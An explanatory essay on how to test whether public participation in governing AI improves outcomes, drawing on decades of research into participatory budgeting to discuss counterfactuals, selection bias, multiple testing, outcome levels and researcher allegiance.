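# Does public participation in governing AI improve outcomes? How to test the claim

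## What is being claimed, and what a fair test compares

Since about 2022, AI companies and a few governments have been asking members of the public how AI systems should behave and what rules should govern them. A public input process is any organised way of collecting non-experts' views on these matters, whether or not the result is binding. Supporters say that such processes produce better systems and better policy. Supporters of participatory budgeting, in which residents propose, discuss and choose how to spend part of a public budget, have made similar claims to city governments. Participatory budgeting began in Brazil in 1989, and researchers have spent two decades evaluating it. Anyone testing the claim about AI can learn from the mistakes in that research.

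One of the bolder versions of the newer claim comes from *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a September 2026 essay by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang. They argue that a global citizens' assembly could slow the development of the most capable AI systems. (A citizens' assembly is a group, drawn by lottery, that learns about an issue, deliberates and makes recommendations.) Borrowing from game theory, they liken the companies and governments in the AI race to hunters after a stag. All would do best by holding to a joint slowdown, and each breaks off for a smaller prize only when it stops trusting the others. Keeping that trust takes verification and a witness whom every party believes. Evaluators whom the companies engage, using thresholds the companies set, cannot reassure a rival, so Landemore and Tang propose an assembly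 that answers to no company or national government.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the law scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) had proposed a smaller and more detailed plan in June. He wants 100 randomly selected Americans to serve two-year terms on a council. After three months of briefing, they would pick three "constitutions" (documents that set out how a model should behave) from submissions by AI companies, research organisations and petitioners with at least 100,000 signatures. A company could ignore the council's choice, but it would then forgo federal contracts that required a model trained to follow one of the three. Frazier thinks few companies would give up that business and expects private buyers to start preferring the same standard.

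### Four claims that travel together

Writing of this kind usually mixes several claims, one of which is about how the models behave. In her essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore cites a 2023 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, refined a model using principles from roughly 1,000 Americans. Its outputs were less biased than the standard model's in some areas. She takes this as evidence that public input "can make a model better".

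Another claim is that participation improves policy. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Kris Rose (2026), who worked on Meta's public forums, writes without qualification that "institutionalizing public input yields superior policy outcomes" and that it rebuilds public confidence. His evidence is all about confidence, and he gives no example of better policy. The main example is Taiwan, where citizens' trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 during Tang's reforms. We can't tell from those two figures how much of the rise came from participation, because Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and faced the pandemic in 2020, and the reforms combined new digital tools with changes in values and communication.

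Some arguments for participation are about power. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Mackenzie Austin (2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions about AI in private and without political accountability. Frazier makes the same objection about the few private actors who write the constitutions. Part of this objection is the moral view that people are owed a say in what affects them, which no experiment could refute. The factual part is whether a given process takes any decision away from those few people.

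A reader who treats the four as one will misjudge the evidence, because any one can hold without the others. Frazier's council might choose constitutions that made models worse at their work, and it would still have shifted power. A company might win trust with a consultation that it then ignored, which is the "participation washing" that Frazier warns about. There is a hint from cities that this second case may occur in practice. Kotanidis and Recchia (2024) report in *Participatory budgeting*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that about 85% of participatory budgeting takes place in countries with immature democracies. They suggest that it may serve there to legitimise the regime and release social tension more than to engage citizens.

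### The precedent in city budgets

Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, grew quickly between 1950 and 1990 and could not keep up with the demand for services in the poor settlements on its edge. The World Resources Institute's case study *Porto Alegre* describes how mayors from the new Workers' Party developed participatory budgeting as a remedy, in line with their democratic socialist ideals.

The process covers investment, such as construction, and runs in a yearly cycle. According to the Local Government Association, which represents councils in England, the city government first presents last year's accounts and the investment plan settled in the previous round of meetings. Debate about the following year then lasts nine months. Neighbourhood assemblies discuss the money for the city's 16 districts, and six thematic assemblies discuss citywide subjects such as transport and health. According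 to SDG16+, a website that collects policy examples, the assemblies vote on priorities and elect delegates, with more delegates for neighbourhoods where more people turn out. The delegates deliberate on the proposals in budget forums, which anyone may attend but where only delegates vote. Some of them then join the Council of the Participatory Budget, which coordinates across the city.

From there the practice spread widely. Kotanidis and Recchia, drawing on a world atlas, put the 2019 total at between 11,690 and 11,825 cases in 71 countries. In the simplest form, residents vote online among projects that officials have already defined. Fuller forms include deliberation and monitoring of the projects. Porto Alegre suspended the process in 2017, and Brazil has largely abandoned it since 2020.

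Participatory budgeting is a useful precedent for AI for two reasons. First, the promised benefits match, in places nearly word for word. Kotanidis and Recchia credit participatory budgeting with more public trust, more accountability and better outcomes from the joint work of professionals and citizens, and Rose expects the same of public input on AI. Second, researchers have studied participatory budgeting long enough to try weak methods, then stronger ones, and to see whether the early findings held up.

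The comparison is weak in other respects. A city can divide its budget by district, so one district can have drains and another a clinic without the two having to agree, but all users of a model share its default behaviour. If half of them want it to write crude political satire and half do not, any single default will disappoint somebody, and settings that each user can change remove only part of the difficulty. The World Resources Institute found that Porto Alegre's method worked well for small neighbourhood infrastructure and less well for large projects, and the behaviour of a model with a billion users is surely closer to a large project. Participation is easier to test in AI in one way, because a developer can train two versions of a model from the same starting point, while a city cannot be run once with assemblies and again without them.

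### How the public gives its views, and what they are supposed to change

The most common form of public input is the survey, which records what people think when they are asked. Justin Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls, each worded differently, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In online voting, participants write short statements about an issue and vote on one another's, and software identifies points of agreement. A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample twice, before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion in small groups. Citizens' assemblies combine sortition, the random selection of a representative group, with deliberation, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* defines as reasoned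 debate among citizens on matters of common concern. Companies have also begun to automate interviews. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer talked with users of the company's model, Claude, in 159 countries. The participants already used Claude and had accepted an invitation, so their answers don't show what non-users want.

Public input about a model usually concerns its behaviour specification, the developer's written statement of how the model should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how OpenAI's specification ranks instructions by authority, with a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override and a larger set of defaults that they can. In Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) mostly favour good judgment over fixed rules. They write mainly for the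 model, whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec chiefly for humans.

Both companies use these documents in training, and both warn that the model may depart from the text. OpenAI says that training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach something that contradicts the document. It also says that training cannot cover every situation, and that a model that gave the right answers in training for the wrong reasons may behave differently in a new situation. So even if a member of the public gets a sentence into the Model Spec, the model may not act differently.

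### The missing comparison

Suppose a company consults the public, revises its specification, and finds a year later that users complain less. To know whether the consultation caused this, we would need to know how much users would have complained without it. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same city, model or policy without participation. Nobody can observe it, because a company cannot both hold and not hold a consultation. Researchers therefore approximate it with a control group of cities, models or people that do not receive what is being tested, and compare them with a treatment group that does.

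A fair test compares an AI specification written with public input to the one the company's own staff would have written in the same months and with the same effort. Comparing it to last year's text would not isolate the effect of public input, because specifications also change for other reasons. OpenAI lists internal problems, policy updates and new products, alongside public feedback, among the recurring causes of changes to the Model Spec.

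A little notation shows what goes wrong when the control group is a poor stand-in. Write D = 1 for a unit that adopted participation and D = 0 for one that did not. Each unit has two potential outcomes: Y(1) is its outcome with participation and Y(0) its outcome without. Only one of the two ever happens. E[ ] means the average, and the vertical bar means "among those with". A study that compares adopters with non-adopters measures

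E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0],

which is the average outcome of the adopters, as it happened, minus the average outcome of the others. Now subtract and add back the same quantity, E[Y(0) | D = 1], the average outcome that the adopters would have had if they had not adopted:

{ E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 1] } + { E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] }.

The first bracket is the effect of participation on the adopters, which is what everyone wants to know. The second is selection bias, the difference that would have existed between the two groups even if nobody had adopted anything. In words:

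observed difference = effect on adopters + selection bias.

This is an identity, so it holds in any data. But a study of this kind gives only the sum, and more data of the same kind will not separate it into its parts.

Porto Alegre shows how the second term can arise. The party that introduced the assemblies was also committed to the poor when it took office, and might well have spent more on poor districts even without the assemblies. If so, a comparison with cities run by other parties would mistake the party's effect for an effect of participation. Comparisons between Brazilian cities give estimates of this bias. The bias can also run the other way. If the companies that consult the public are the ones in most trouble with it, the public would have trusted them little anyway, and a simple comparison will make consultation look useless or harmful when it may have helped.

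Random assignment deals with this. If a coin flip determines which units get participation, adopters and non-adopters do not differ systematically in their politics, wealth or anything else. The second bracket is then zero on average, and the observed difference is an unbiased estimate of the effect. Chance can still put most of the well-run towns in one group, especially when there are only a few towns. Researchers report this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. If the study were repeated many times, the usual 95% interval would contain the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions, on average. The interval accounts only for chance, so a study with a badly chosen control group can have a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

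The notation also requires that one unit's treatment not affect the others, which may not hold for AI. Frazier hopes that private buyers will follow the federal standard. If they did, companies that never sought a federal contract would also change their models. The difference between participating and non-participating companies would then shrink towards zero, even though his council was having a large effect.

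### Four links from input to outcome

Participation improves outcomes only if four things happen in order: a process collects input, a decision-maker changes a decision because of it (called uptake), the system or policy changes accordingly, and people are better off as a result. In a city, for example, the assembly votes for a sewer, the government budgets for it, a contractor builds it, and fewer children fall ill.

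It is easy to find cases where a link failed. Facebook once put some of its platform policies to a vote of its users, and Frazier reports that low turnout doomed the effort, so it failed at the first link. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to prototype ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never came close to what the company's reach could support. The claim about power needs only the first two links, because once the public has changed a decision, some power has shifted, whatever happens afterwards. Claims about better models and better policy need all four.

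For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of a series of prompts. A model OpenAI had built to apply its Model Spec ranked the same responses, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The exercise did gather public input, but only from people who could read English and only on prompts the company had chosen.

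At the second link, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. This is better evidence of uptake than most companies have offered. But the reviewers weighed the public's preferences alongside changes to the model that were already under way, and the company did not say which of the adopted revisions its staff would have made anyway. The third link was still a promise at publication, since the revisions were due in the next release of the Model Spec and training had yet to follow. At the fourth link, OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants or measure the effect on people who use the model.

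## Choosing outcomes: process, influence, behaviour and welfare

The outcomes an evaluator should measure depend on why participation would help. There are several explanations, and a study can distinguish between them because they predict different results.

### Why participation might improve results

Officials may lack information that the public has. A city engineer may not know which street floods every March, and a developer in California may not know which answers a nurse in Lagos would find useless. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, set out the more general idea that people know what is good for them, or at least know it better than ethics experts do. A simple test is to have staff write down, before the consultation, what they expect the public to recommend. If staff predict the recommendations correctly, the public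 told them nothing new, and any improvement has some other cause. If staff are wrong, and people do better under the decisions staff failed to predict, that suggests the public's information helped.

Accountability affects how a decision is carried out. An official who must present accounts to the same residents every year, as in Porto Alegre, has a reason to make sure a budgeted drain gets built. If this is how participatory budgeting helps, the gap between what the city budgeted and what contractors built should narrow, especially where residents inspect the work. If uninspected projects do equally well, accountability is not the cause. For an AI model, the corresponding gap is between its published behaviour specification and what it does.

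Another argument is that a large and varied group makes fewer mistakes than a small one. This argument usually rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns a vote between a right and a wrong option. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time in a group of 101 voters and almost always in a group of 1,001. But when each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and in a larger group even less often.

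Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters almost never judge independently. Versions of the theorem with weaker assumptions exist, but anyone relying on them would have to show that those assumptions hold for the AI question at hand. A company could also apply the theorem to a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, but the public is often consulted about a model's values because nobody knows whether there is one. A mixed group beating an equally large group of experts on questions with known answers would support the argument for participation.

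People may also be more willing to accept a decision, or help carry it out, if they had a part in it. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose infrastructure proposals either by direct vote or at the usual meetings, which village officials and group representatives dominated. Villagers given a direct vote were 16 percentage points more likely to say they would contribute labour to the construction, though they were not bound to do so.

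Grillos, in *Participation improves collective decisions (when it involves deliberation)*, measured work that people actually did. In a Nairobi laboratory, 570 people in teams of five earned money for a shared fund by doing one of three computer tasks. Some teams chose the task by majority vote, some talked until they all agreed, and some were assigned one at random. After adjusting for people's existing skill at the task, Grillos found that taking part in the choice had no detectable effect on effort. This is a reason to give less weight to promises like the Indonesian ones, although ten minutes at a screen is a poor substitute for digging a drain that one will use for years. A test of this mechanism should count hours worked or taxes paid. For AI, it might count how often users try to get round a model's refusals.

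### Why it might not

Organised groups can capture an open process because they are the ones who turn up. To detect capture, an evaluator can ask both a random sample of residents and the organised groups what they want, then see whose answers the final choice more closely matches. Olken made a similar comparison with village elites. Each village proposed one general project and one that only women chose. For the women's project, direct voting moved the chosen sites to poorer hamlets, an apparent gain for poorer women, but it also moved the types of project closer to what the elites preferred. Olken attributes this to the vote coming at the end, after elites in the poorer hamlets had influenced which ideas reached the list. The same problem can arise when a company lets the public vote on options its staff wrote.

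Public input may also displace expertise. If so, a model trained on the public's principles should do worse on questions with a known answer, such as whether two drugs are safe together. The objection is much weaker if the model does equally well on those questions and differs only on matters of taste or value.

People also form some preferences without knowing the trade-offs. Someone may ask for a model that never gives risky medical advice, not realising that it will also refuse many ordinary questions about health. Researchers can test for this by explaining the trade-offs and asking again. The share of people who change their minds indicates how poor a guide the first answers were to what people want.

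Participation also takes time. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) records the criticism that a duty to participate works like a regressive tax, falling hardest on the poor. An evaluation that leaves out the hours people spend participating will overstate the benefit.

### Four levels of outcome

Each link in the chain from input to outcome has its own kind of measure.

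| Level | Question | Budgeting example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Who took part, and were they satisfied? | Poor residents attend the assemblies in proportion to their numbers | Participants resemble the model's users and think the discussion was fair |
| Influence | Did a decision change? | The city funds a sewer it would otherwise have left out | The company rewrites a rule its staff would have kept |
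| Behaviour | Did spending or the model change? | The city pays for the sewer and a contractor lays the pipe | The model answers the same prompts differently |
| Welfare | Are people better off? | Fewer children fall ill | Fewer users come to harm by acting on bad advice |

An attendance sheet and a questionnaire are enough to measure process, but influence, behaviour and welfare are each harder to measure than the level before. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) reviews the documents of four urban AI projects and concludes that an outsider can rarely connect a particular contribution to a particular change in the system. It proposes a public ledger that would link each contribution to the change it prompted and to a test that anyone could run on the model before and after the change, and again on later versions. The ledger would be a real advance in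 measuring influence and behaviour, but it would not show whether staff would have made the same change unprompted. *Participatory budgeting and well-being* (Touchton, McNulty and Wampler, 2023) found very few rigorous large comparisons of welfare even for city budgets, where public participation began thirty years earlier.

Olken's villages show that a programme can do well on process without improving welfare. Across both kinds of project, the share of villagers who said the choice matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher with direct voting than with meetings, and satisfaction with the programme was 13 points higher. Approval of the village head and of Indonesia's president did not change, so the villagers were not simply happier with government in general. Satisfaction also rose for the general project, where the mix of roads, irrigation and water systems stayed the same.

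His study ended before construction, so illustrating the welfare level requires a hypothetical example. In this one, a village would choose the same road under either procedure, and the road shortens the walk to market by 20 minutes. Voting raised satisfaction by 13 points in the study, and it would make these villagers more pleased with their road too, but it would not shorten their walk any further.

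Whether people expect to benefit is an imperfect measure of their welfare. In Olken's survey, the share who expected to benefit personally was 18 percentage points higher with direct voting. About two-thirds of that effect remained after he controlled for the project's type, its location and how well it fitted each person's stated preferences, so the answers partly measured how people felt about the procedure. A company would have the same problem if it asked the people who had helped to write a model's principles whether the model had improved. It should instead ask people who do not know which version they are using.

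### Finding success that isn't there

An evaluator who picks the outcomes after seeing the results can make almost any programme look good. Casey and colleagues studied a programme in Sierra Leone that gave villages grants and required them to include women and young adults in running the projects. They had dozens of ways to measure whether village institutions had become more democratic. Before analysing the follow-up data, they filed a pre-analysis plan, a public document that fixes the outcomes and the analysis. They found no lasting change in institutions on those outcomes. They then showed that without the plan they could have reached either of two opposite, wrong conclusions about those institutions.

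The arithmetic explains how this happens even to honest people. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Suppose a programme has no effect on anything, and an evaluator tests 20 outcomes that are independent of one another. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

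1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Half of these false positives will look like benefits and half like harms. The chance of at least one apparent benefit is about 40%, as is the chance of at least one apparent harm, so advocates and critics are equally likely to have a false positive to cite.

Real outcomes are rarely independent. People who think a process was fair usually also say they were satisfied with it, and the more closely outcomes move together, the closer the overall risk of a false positive falls to 5%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result must meet a threshold of 0.25%, which keeps the overall risk below 5%. The study may then miss real but modest effects, so it is better to name one or two main outcomes at the start. Grillos applied a correction for multiple tests to a secondary finding, that people persuaded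 by their team then worked harder. The finding met the ordinary threshold but not the corrected one, and Grillos reports it as only suggestive.

A subtler mistake is to use a circular outcome, which defines success as agreement with the people consulted. If a company asks the public what a model should do, trains the model to do it, and then reports that the model agrees with the public, it has shown that the training worked. OpenAI's 80% agreement score is one such measure. This kind of score is a sensible test of influence, or of whether a model represents the public. But using it as evidence that the model is better assumes that the public is right, and the public might be wrong. Scoring the model against a fresh sample of people would show that the result extends beyond the original participants, but it would still rely on that assumption.

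Grillos's experiment shows that agreement can be a poor guide to the quality of a decision. Teams shared their earnings equally, so the best task for each team was the one at which its members were most skilled as a group. Grillos could identify that task from practice rounds.

| How the team chose | Members who got their first choice | Teams that chose the best task |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | About 33% | About 30% |
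| Majority vote | Just over 51% | Under 40% |
| Discussion to consensus | About 48% | Over 65% |

The teams that talked earned 9% more than the teams that voted, apparently because members told one another what they were good at. But an evaluator who scored the procedures by how many people got what they had asked for would have put voting slightly ahead. Grillos could tell that talking led to better decisions only because the game had a best answer that did not depend on anyone's opinion. Most political questions have no such answer, and Grillos says researchers can hardly define a good decision on them without imposing their own values.

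### The objection that participation is owed

Some supporters would say that looking for better outcomes misses the point, because people have a right to a say in what governs them. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that listening to those whom a system affects is part of treating them as equals, and that it matters even if the results are no better. They draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no such power in return. They also cite research on perceived fairness. In one experiment, groups could discuss and change the way an algorithm had divided some goods. Four-fifths of the groups changed nothing, yet people thought the process fairer. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that participants may have thought so because they discovered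 that the division was already the best available. Even on the reading they prefer, the experiment shows that people value being heard but doesn't establish that they have a right to it.

The best-known case against democratising AI is Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022). As *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) reconstructs his main argument, participation takes money and time and may produce worse decisions, so it needs a justification. The need to make power legitimate could justify it where an institution coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or binds them into a system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI does none of these by itself. A court that uses a risk score was already coercive, and citizens already have democratic means of controlling courts, so further participation would be redundant. It would also cause injustice, because the most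 marginalised people have the least time and money to take part. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

Wielinga and Buijsman identify a weakness in Himmelreich's argument about pervasive effects. Social networks and search engines could not exist without their algorithms, they reply, so there is no older institution behind them that citizens already control. I find no good answer to this in Himmelreich's argument as they report it. Their other example is that civil servants in Dutch towns develop algorithms at their own discretion, without a political decision. This is less damaging, because it looks like a gap that Himmelreich's more democratic administration would close.

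Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that AI coerces us because medicine, finance and the courts have absorbed it and nobody in a modern society can opt out. But nobody can opt out of the electricity grid either, and few people think that citizens' panels should oversee every part of it. Steingrüber and Baum have a sharper test. An assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user coerces nobody if the user can easily switch to another assistant or walk to the shop, but it may coerce if everyone has to shop through it. On this view, much depends on how many differently trained models people can choose from, and competition might remove the coercion without any consultation. Steingrüber and Baum also ask what would justify the voting rules to someone who rejects them, and they favour a mixture of expert judgment and public input.

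The dispute is still open. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) accepts that democratising AI may have drawbacks but rejects eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions. *Power to the People?* (2022) favours participation but concedes that exercises run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics.

An evaluator does not have to settle any of this, but must keep the two kinds of argument separate. Even if Wielinga and Buijsman are right, it does not follow that a model shaped by the public gives better or worse medical advice. A good trial that found no gain in welfare would not weaken their argument either, because they never claimed there would be one. A null result would matter, however, to anyone who holds that democracy has value in itself only if it also works, a view that *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*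 (2024) attributes to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson.

The intrinsic argument does have some requirements that can be tested. Wielinga and Buijsman require decision-makers to take what people say seriously, so a consultation whose report nobody reads fails by their standard, even if the participants enjoyed it. The relevant evidence is whether participation influenced decisions. Supporters can't fairly promise better outcomes before a study and then, when it finds none, say that outcomes were never the point, because that means choosing which outcome to measure after seeing the result.

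### Better according to whom

Nearly everyone would count some outcomes as improvements, such as fewer sick children or fewer false statements about drug doses, but people disagree about others. If one group wants a model to argue both sides of abortion and another wants it to decline the subject, an evaluator who scores either behaviour as "better" takes a side. An evaluator who averages the two groups' ratings also takes a side, usually the larger group's. When outcomes are contested, it is more honest to publish each group's rating and let readers weigh them.

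Even when everyone agrees on the measure, an average can hide a loss to some people. Suppose a change to a model makes four-fifths of its users better off by one point on some scale and the rest worse off by three. The average rises by 0.2 points, but the fifth who are worse off might be speakers of a minority language or people the consultation failed to recruit. The pooled figure in Olken's results for the women's project also conceals a difference between groups. Women, who had the vote on the project, were more satisfied with the choice when they voted directly, while men showed no clear change.

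Reporting results by group brings back the problem of multiple tests, since four outcomes for five groups make 20 tests. The evaluator should therefore name the groups and outcomes in advance, and recruit enough people from each group to detect a harm that would matter.

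## Case studies and the people who write them

Most evaluations of participatory budgeting are case studies. A researcher attends the assemblies of one city or a handful of cities, interviews delegates and officials, hands out a questionnaire and reads the accounts. These studies can describe in detail how the process works, but they have no control group. Many of the researchers want participation to succeed, and some work for organisations that promote it.

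### Thirty-seven studies

*The impact of participatory budgeting on health and wellbeing* (Campbell, Escobar and colleagues, 2018) searched 21 databases for evaluations, with no restriction on date or language. The search found 1,458 references, but only 37 studies contained an original analysis of how participatory budgeting affects health, society, politics or public spending. An estimated 2,000 to 2,700 programmes existed worldwide at the time.

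Twenty-three of the 37 studies were case studies, of which ten covered a single programme and 13 covered several. Another 13 were statistical studies without random assignment. The last was a randomised trial in Russia, whose evaluators the review lists as the project's own consultants. Most of the studies concerned process, with 26 examining political outcomes such as whether poor people came to the meetings or whether participants later became more active in politics. Twenty of those 26 were case studies. Eight studies examined health or social outcomes such as infant mortality, poverty and schooling.

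Campbell and colleagues also recorded who funded the studies. A government or non-governmental funder was named in 38% and an academic one in 21%. The other 41%, about 15 studies, named no funder. Often there is none to name, as when a lecturer does fieldwork on her ordinary salary, but readers cannot distinguish these studies from ones that left out a sponsor. Academics carried out 76% of the evaluations. Campbell and colleagues attribute the other 24% to non-governmental organisations, although their table lists two of these as government evaluations. The World Bank, which recommends participatory budgeting as good practice, produced one of the studies of Porto Alegre and helped fund a comparison of Brazilian cities.

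Campbell and colleagues counted the studies of each kind but did not grade their quality, and their figures stop in May 2018. The literature has grown since then. *The journey of participatory budgeting* (Bartocci, Grossi and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on the subject as a whole, and *Looking Back at 25 Years of Participatory Budgeting in Asia* (Du, Chng and colleagues, 2025) reviews one region.

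### What a case study is good for

A good case study can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about in a questionnaire. The supplement to *The impact of Participatory Budgeting on health and wellbeing* summarises each study, and some of the most interesting results are unflattering ones from people who sat in on the meetings. Talpin observed 54 meetings in Italy, where a fifth of the participants never spoke in the working groups. Turnover was high, and many participants who had arrived with no interest in politics grew cynical and came to dislike it. Judged by attendance alone, all of these people would have counted as successes. In Peru, McNulty found that poverty and expectations about women's duties kept women away from the meetings, which planners could do something about. Célérier and Cuenca Botey found that residents who became budget councillors in Porto Alegre gained skills and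 status, but some drifted away from the groups they had come from.

Case studies can also establish what caused a single outcome. Suppose the minutes show that the engineers had scheduled a road, the assembly voted for a sewer, and the city then dropped the road and built the sewer. That is good evidence that the assembly changed the decision, and data from 500 other cities would add little to it. Such evidence matters a great deal for the claim that participation shifts power.

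A case study of one city can't give an average effect. The researcher can't observe what would have happened without participation, and has to infer it from the city's past or guess what the mayor would have done. Even if the guess is right, the answer holds only for that city. To get an average, a researcher needs cities picked by a rule that doesn't depend on how well they did, but people usually pick cases where something interesting is happening.

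### Porto Alegre, again

Seven of the 37 studies concern Porto Alegre. The city deserves the attention because it invented the process, but it is a bad guide to what other cities should expect. Spada and Ryan, in *The failure to examine failures in democratic innovation* (2017), suggest that a sample of participatory processes over time would probably show Porto Alegre's results to be atypical. One reason, according to Campbell and colleagues, is that the concern with social justice that shaped the original programme has often faded in copies.

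There is a statistical reason too. A programme's measured success is partly its true effect and partly luck, such as a good harvest of tax revenue or an unusually able official. The programmes that become famous tend to have had plenty of both. If the two parts are independent and follow bell curves, the best estimate of a programme's true effect is

average + r × (measured result − average),

where r is the share of the variation between programmes that comes from real differences in effect. Suppose half of the variation is luck, so r = 0.5, and a city scores 20 points above the average programme. Its true advantage is then probably nearer 10 points. A second city that copied everything perfectly would look like a disappointment, even though nothing had gone wrong. This is regression to the mean, and it affects any field that learns from its star pupils. An AI company that reads about the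 most celebrated public consultation and repeats it should expect less.

### Bias without dishonesty

Researcher allegiance is an evaluator's prior commitment to, or stake in, the programme being evaluated. An evaluation involves dozens of decisions with no obviously right answer, and an evaluator who expects the programme to work can make each one honestly and still reach a flattering result.

The choice of site can skew a case study. The Scottish Government's *Evaluation of participatory budgeting activity in Scotland 2016-2018* reports that the government began promoting participatory budgeting in 2014 and paid for training in councils that volunteered. Those councils are likely to have keener staff, so their results are weak evidence of how participatory budgeting would work in reluctant ones. The government also commissioned the evaluation from Glasgow Caledonian University, and in 2017,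 before the evaluators had finished, it agreed that communities would have a say over 1% of council budgets.

The choice of which outcome to measure matters just as much. According to the supplement, a study in Peru by Jaramillo and Wright found that participatory budgeting increased the number of agricultural services that municipalities provided, but people judged the services less effective than those of 2001, before the process became compulsory. An evaluator could accurately report a success by counting services, but not by asking people how effective they were.

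The World Bank's study of Porto Alegre shows that a city's apparent success can depend on how it is compared with others. Infant mortality fell faster in state capitals without participatory budgeting, but Porto Alegre had started from a lower rate and had less room to improve. In a made-up example, deaths per 1,000 births fall from 20 to 14 in a city with participatory budgeting and from 60 to 45 in cities without it. The cities without it have the larger absolute drop (15 against 6), but the city with it has the larger percentage drop (30% against 25%), so a critic and a supporter could each honestly choose the measure that favors their side.

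A case study's findings can depend on when it stops. Da Silva found that in one Brazilian case the money favoured disadvantaged areas between 2002 and 2005, but that this effect weakened between 2005 and 2008. A report written in 2005 would have missed the weakening. Trials have a similar problem. If an evaluator tests the data after each of five equal batches and stops at the first statistically significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14%, even though each test uses the usual 5% threshold.

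The last choice is what to publish. Spada and Ryan examined seven journals from 2006 to July 2016 and found 151 empirical articles on deliberation and related innovations. Of these, 97 (64%) presented best practices and 28 dealt with variation in quality. Only seven (under 5%) studied something their authors regarded as a failure, and none of the seven appeared in the top five political science journals. Yet on average only about half of the participatory budgeting programmes in Brazil's larger cities survived a four-year term of city government. A programme can end for reasons other than failure, such as a new mayor, but it's hard to believe that only one in twenty fails when so many close.

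One of the two authors did all the coding, knowing what they were looking for, so some of the caution they recommend also applies to their own numbers. But simple arithmetic shows how selective reporting can inflate the success rate. If 50 of 100 programmes succeed, and researchers write up 30 of the successes and three of the failures, 91% of the published cases will be successes.

Spada and Ryan explain the pattern mostly by incentives. Firms that run participation exercises need academic approval to survive in a crowded market, and political opponents may use the smallest criticism to close a programme. Organisers increasingly ask academics on their research boards to sign confidentiality agreements. Academics who want to be invited back have a reason to study whether participants learned something, which they usually did, rather than whether any policy changed. Spada and Ryan also warn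 against deciding after a bad result that the process "wasn't really deliberation", because doing so makes the theory impossible to disprove.

The usual protections are rare in this field. Muradova, Ryan and colleagues, in *Opening Up?* (2025), checked a random sample of 1,099 empirical articles on democratic innovations published between 1970 and mid-2021. None had registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance. Fewer than 1% repeated an earlier study, and about 4% made their materials fully available. The figure for materials is somewhat unfair to ethnographers, who can't always publish their interview notes without exposing the people in them. But finding no preregistered articles in a random sample of this size implies that their true share was very probably below 0.3%.

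### How large the bias can be

Psychotherapy researchers have measured allegiance directly, because therapists tend to belong to a school and test it against others. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* pooled 30 meta-analyses covering 240 trials. Effects for the favoured therapy were larger in trials showing evidence of allegiance, with a relative odds ratio of 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). If neutral researchers found that a therapy and its rival each helped 50 patients in 100, supporters of the therapy would be expected to find that it helped about 57, with the rival still at 50. The confidence interval for that figure runs from 51 to 62, so the bias might be trivial or as large as many real treatment effects. All the trials were randomised, so random assignment alone does not remove the problem. The bias was clear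 for every form of therapy except cognitive behavioural therapy.

Education research shows a similar pattern. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) reports the result in its title for evaluations of teaching programmes in the What Works Clearinghouse, an American database. The abstract in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) mentions evidence that the programmes developers evaluated were not simply more effective, which counts against the defence that developers pay for studies of their best programmes. Kappan, an education magazine, reports Wolf's possible explanations, which include unpublished failures, the exclusion of pupils unlikely to benefit, and tests that the developers wrote themselves. A company that trains a model on public input and then writes its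 own test of the model is in much the same position as a developer who writes the test for its own teaching programme.

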